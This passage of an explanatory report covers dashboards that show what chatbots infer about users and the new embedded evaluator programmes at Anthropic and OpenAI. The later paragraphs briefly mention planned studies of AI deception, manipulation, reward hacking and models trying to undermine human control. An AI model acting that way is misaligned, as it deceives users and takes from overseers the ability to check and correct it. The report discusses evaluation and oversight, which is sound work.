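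Participants in the TalkTuner study liked having the controls, but five found it uncomfortable to see what the model had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. The participants were mostly students and researchers, so other people may react differently. TalkTuner displayed what the model inferred during a conversation, not a stored user vector. A dashboard for user vectors could use similar labels, but it would show only the traits someone had thought to measure.

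A successor, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), focused on the chatbot's own traits. People designed a chatbot for emotional support, and the software showed them predictions of its empathy, sycophancy and other traits. It made these predictions by comparing the activations for each person's instructions with a vector for each trait. Users needed the help, since they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. The display increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs. This is worrying for an audit, because a dashboard that reassures people without changing what they do could make a bad vector harder to notice.

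Later versions update the display during a conversation. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 tools for looking inside models, but only TalkTuner and the two versions of Neural Transparency are for ordinary users. Huang and colleagues also imagine a "Latent Mirror", which nobody has built. With it, someone who keeps getting low-salt recipes could discover that the model has inferred an illness, see which remark led to this, and switch the inference off. Such a tool would give the legal right of access some practical meaning, but Huang and colleagues warn that the same detailed picture of a user could be used for targeted advertising.

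### Outside evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, partly because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model. The argument is especially strong for user vectors, because a provider builds them after release and testing the model without them doesn't show what they do.

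Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

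If Anthropic kept user vectors, they would probably count as customer data. METR could then publish how often personalized replies broke a rule, but not the details of any individual user's case. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the public needs the rate more than the details.

Who pays the auditor is another concern. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate Anthropic from the inside. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work.

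In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's six-week project, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is the closest to this subject. Its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They could check whether those tests are ever run with personalization switched on. Apollo's six people have four months, but they will study whether models try to undermine human control, which is a different problem. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

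OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

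An evaluator auditing user vectors would need the records, a way to run the model with any vector on or off, and the right to choose which users to test. The evaluator could draw account numbers at random and run standard prompts with those vectors loaded, without reading anyone's emails. If the company picked the 149 users itself, the 95 percent figure would no longer hold.
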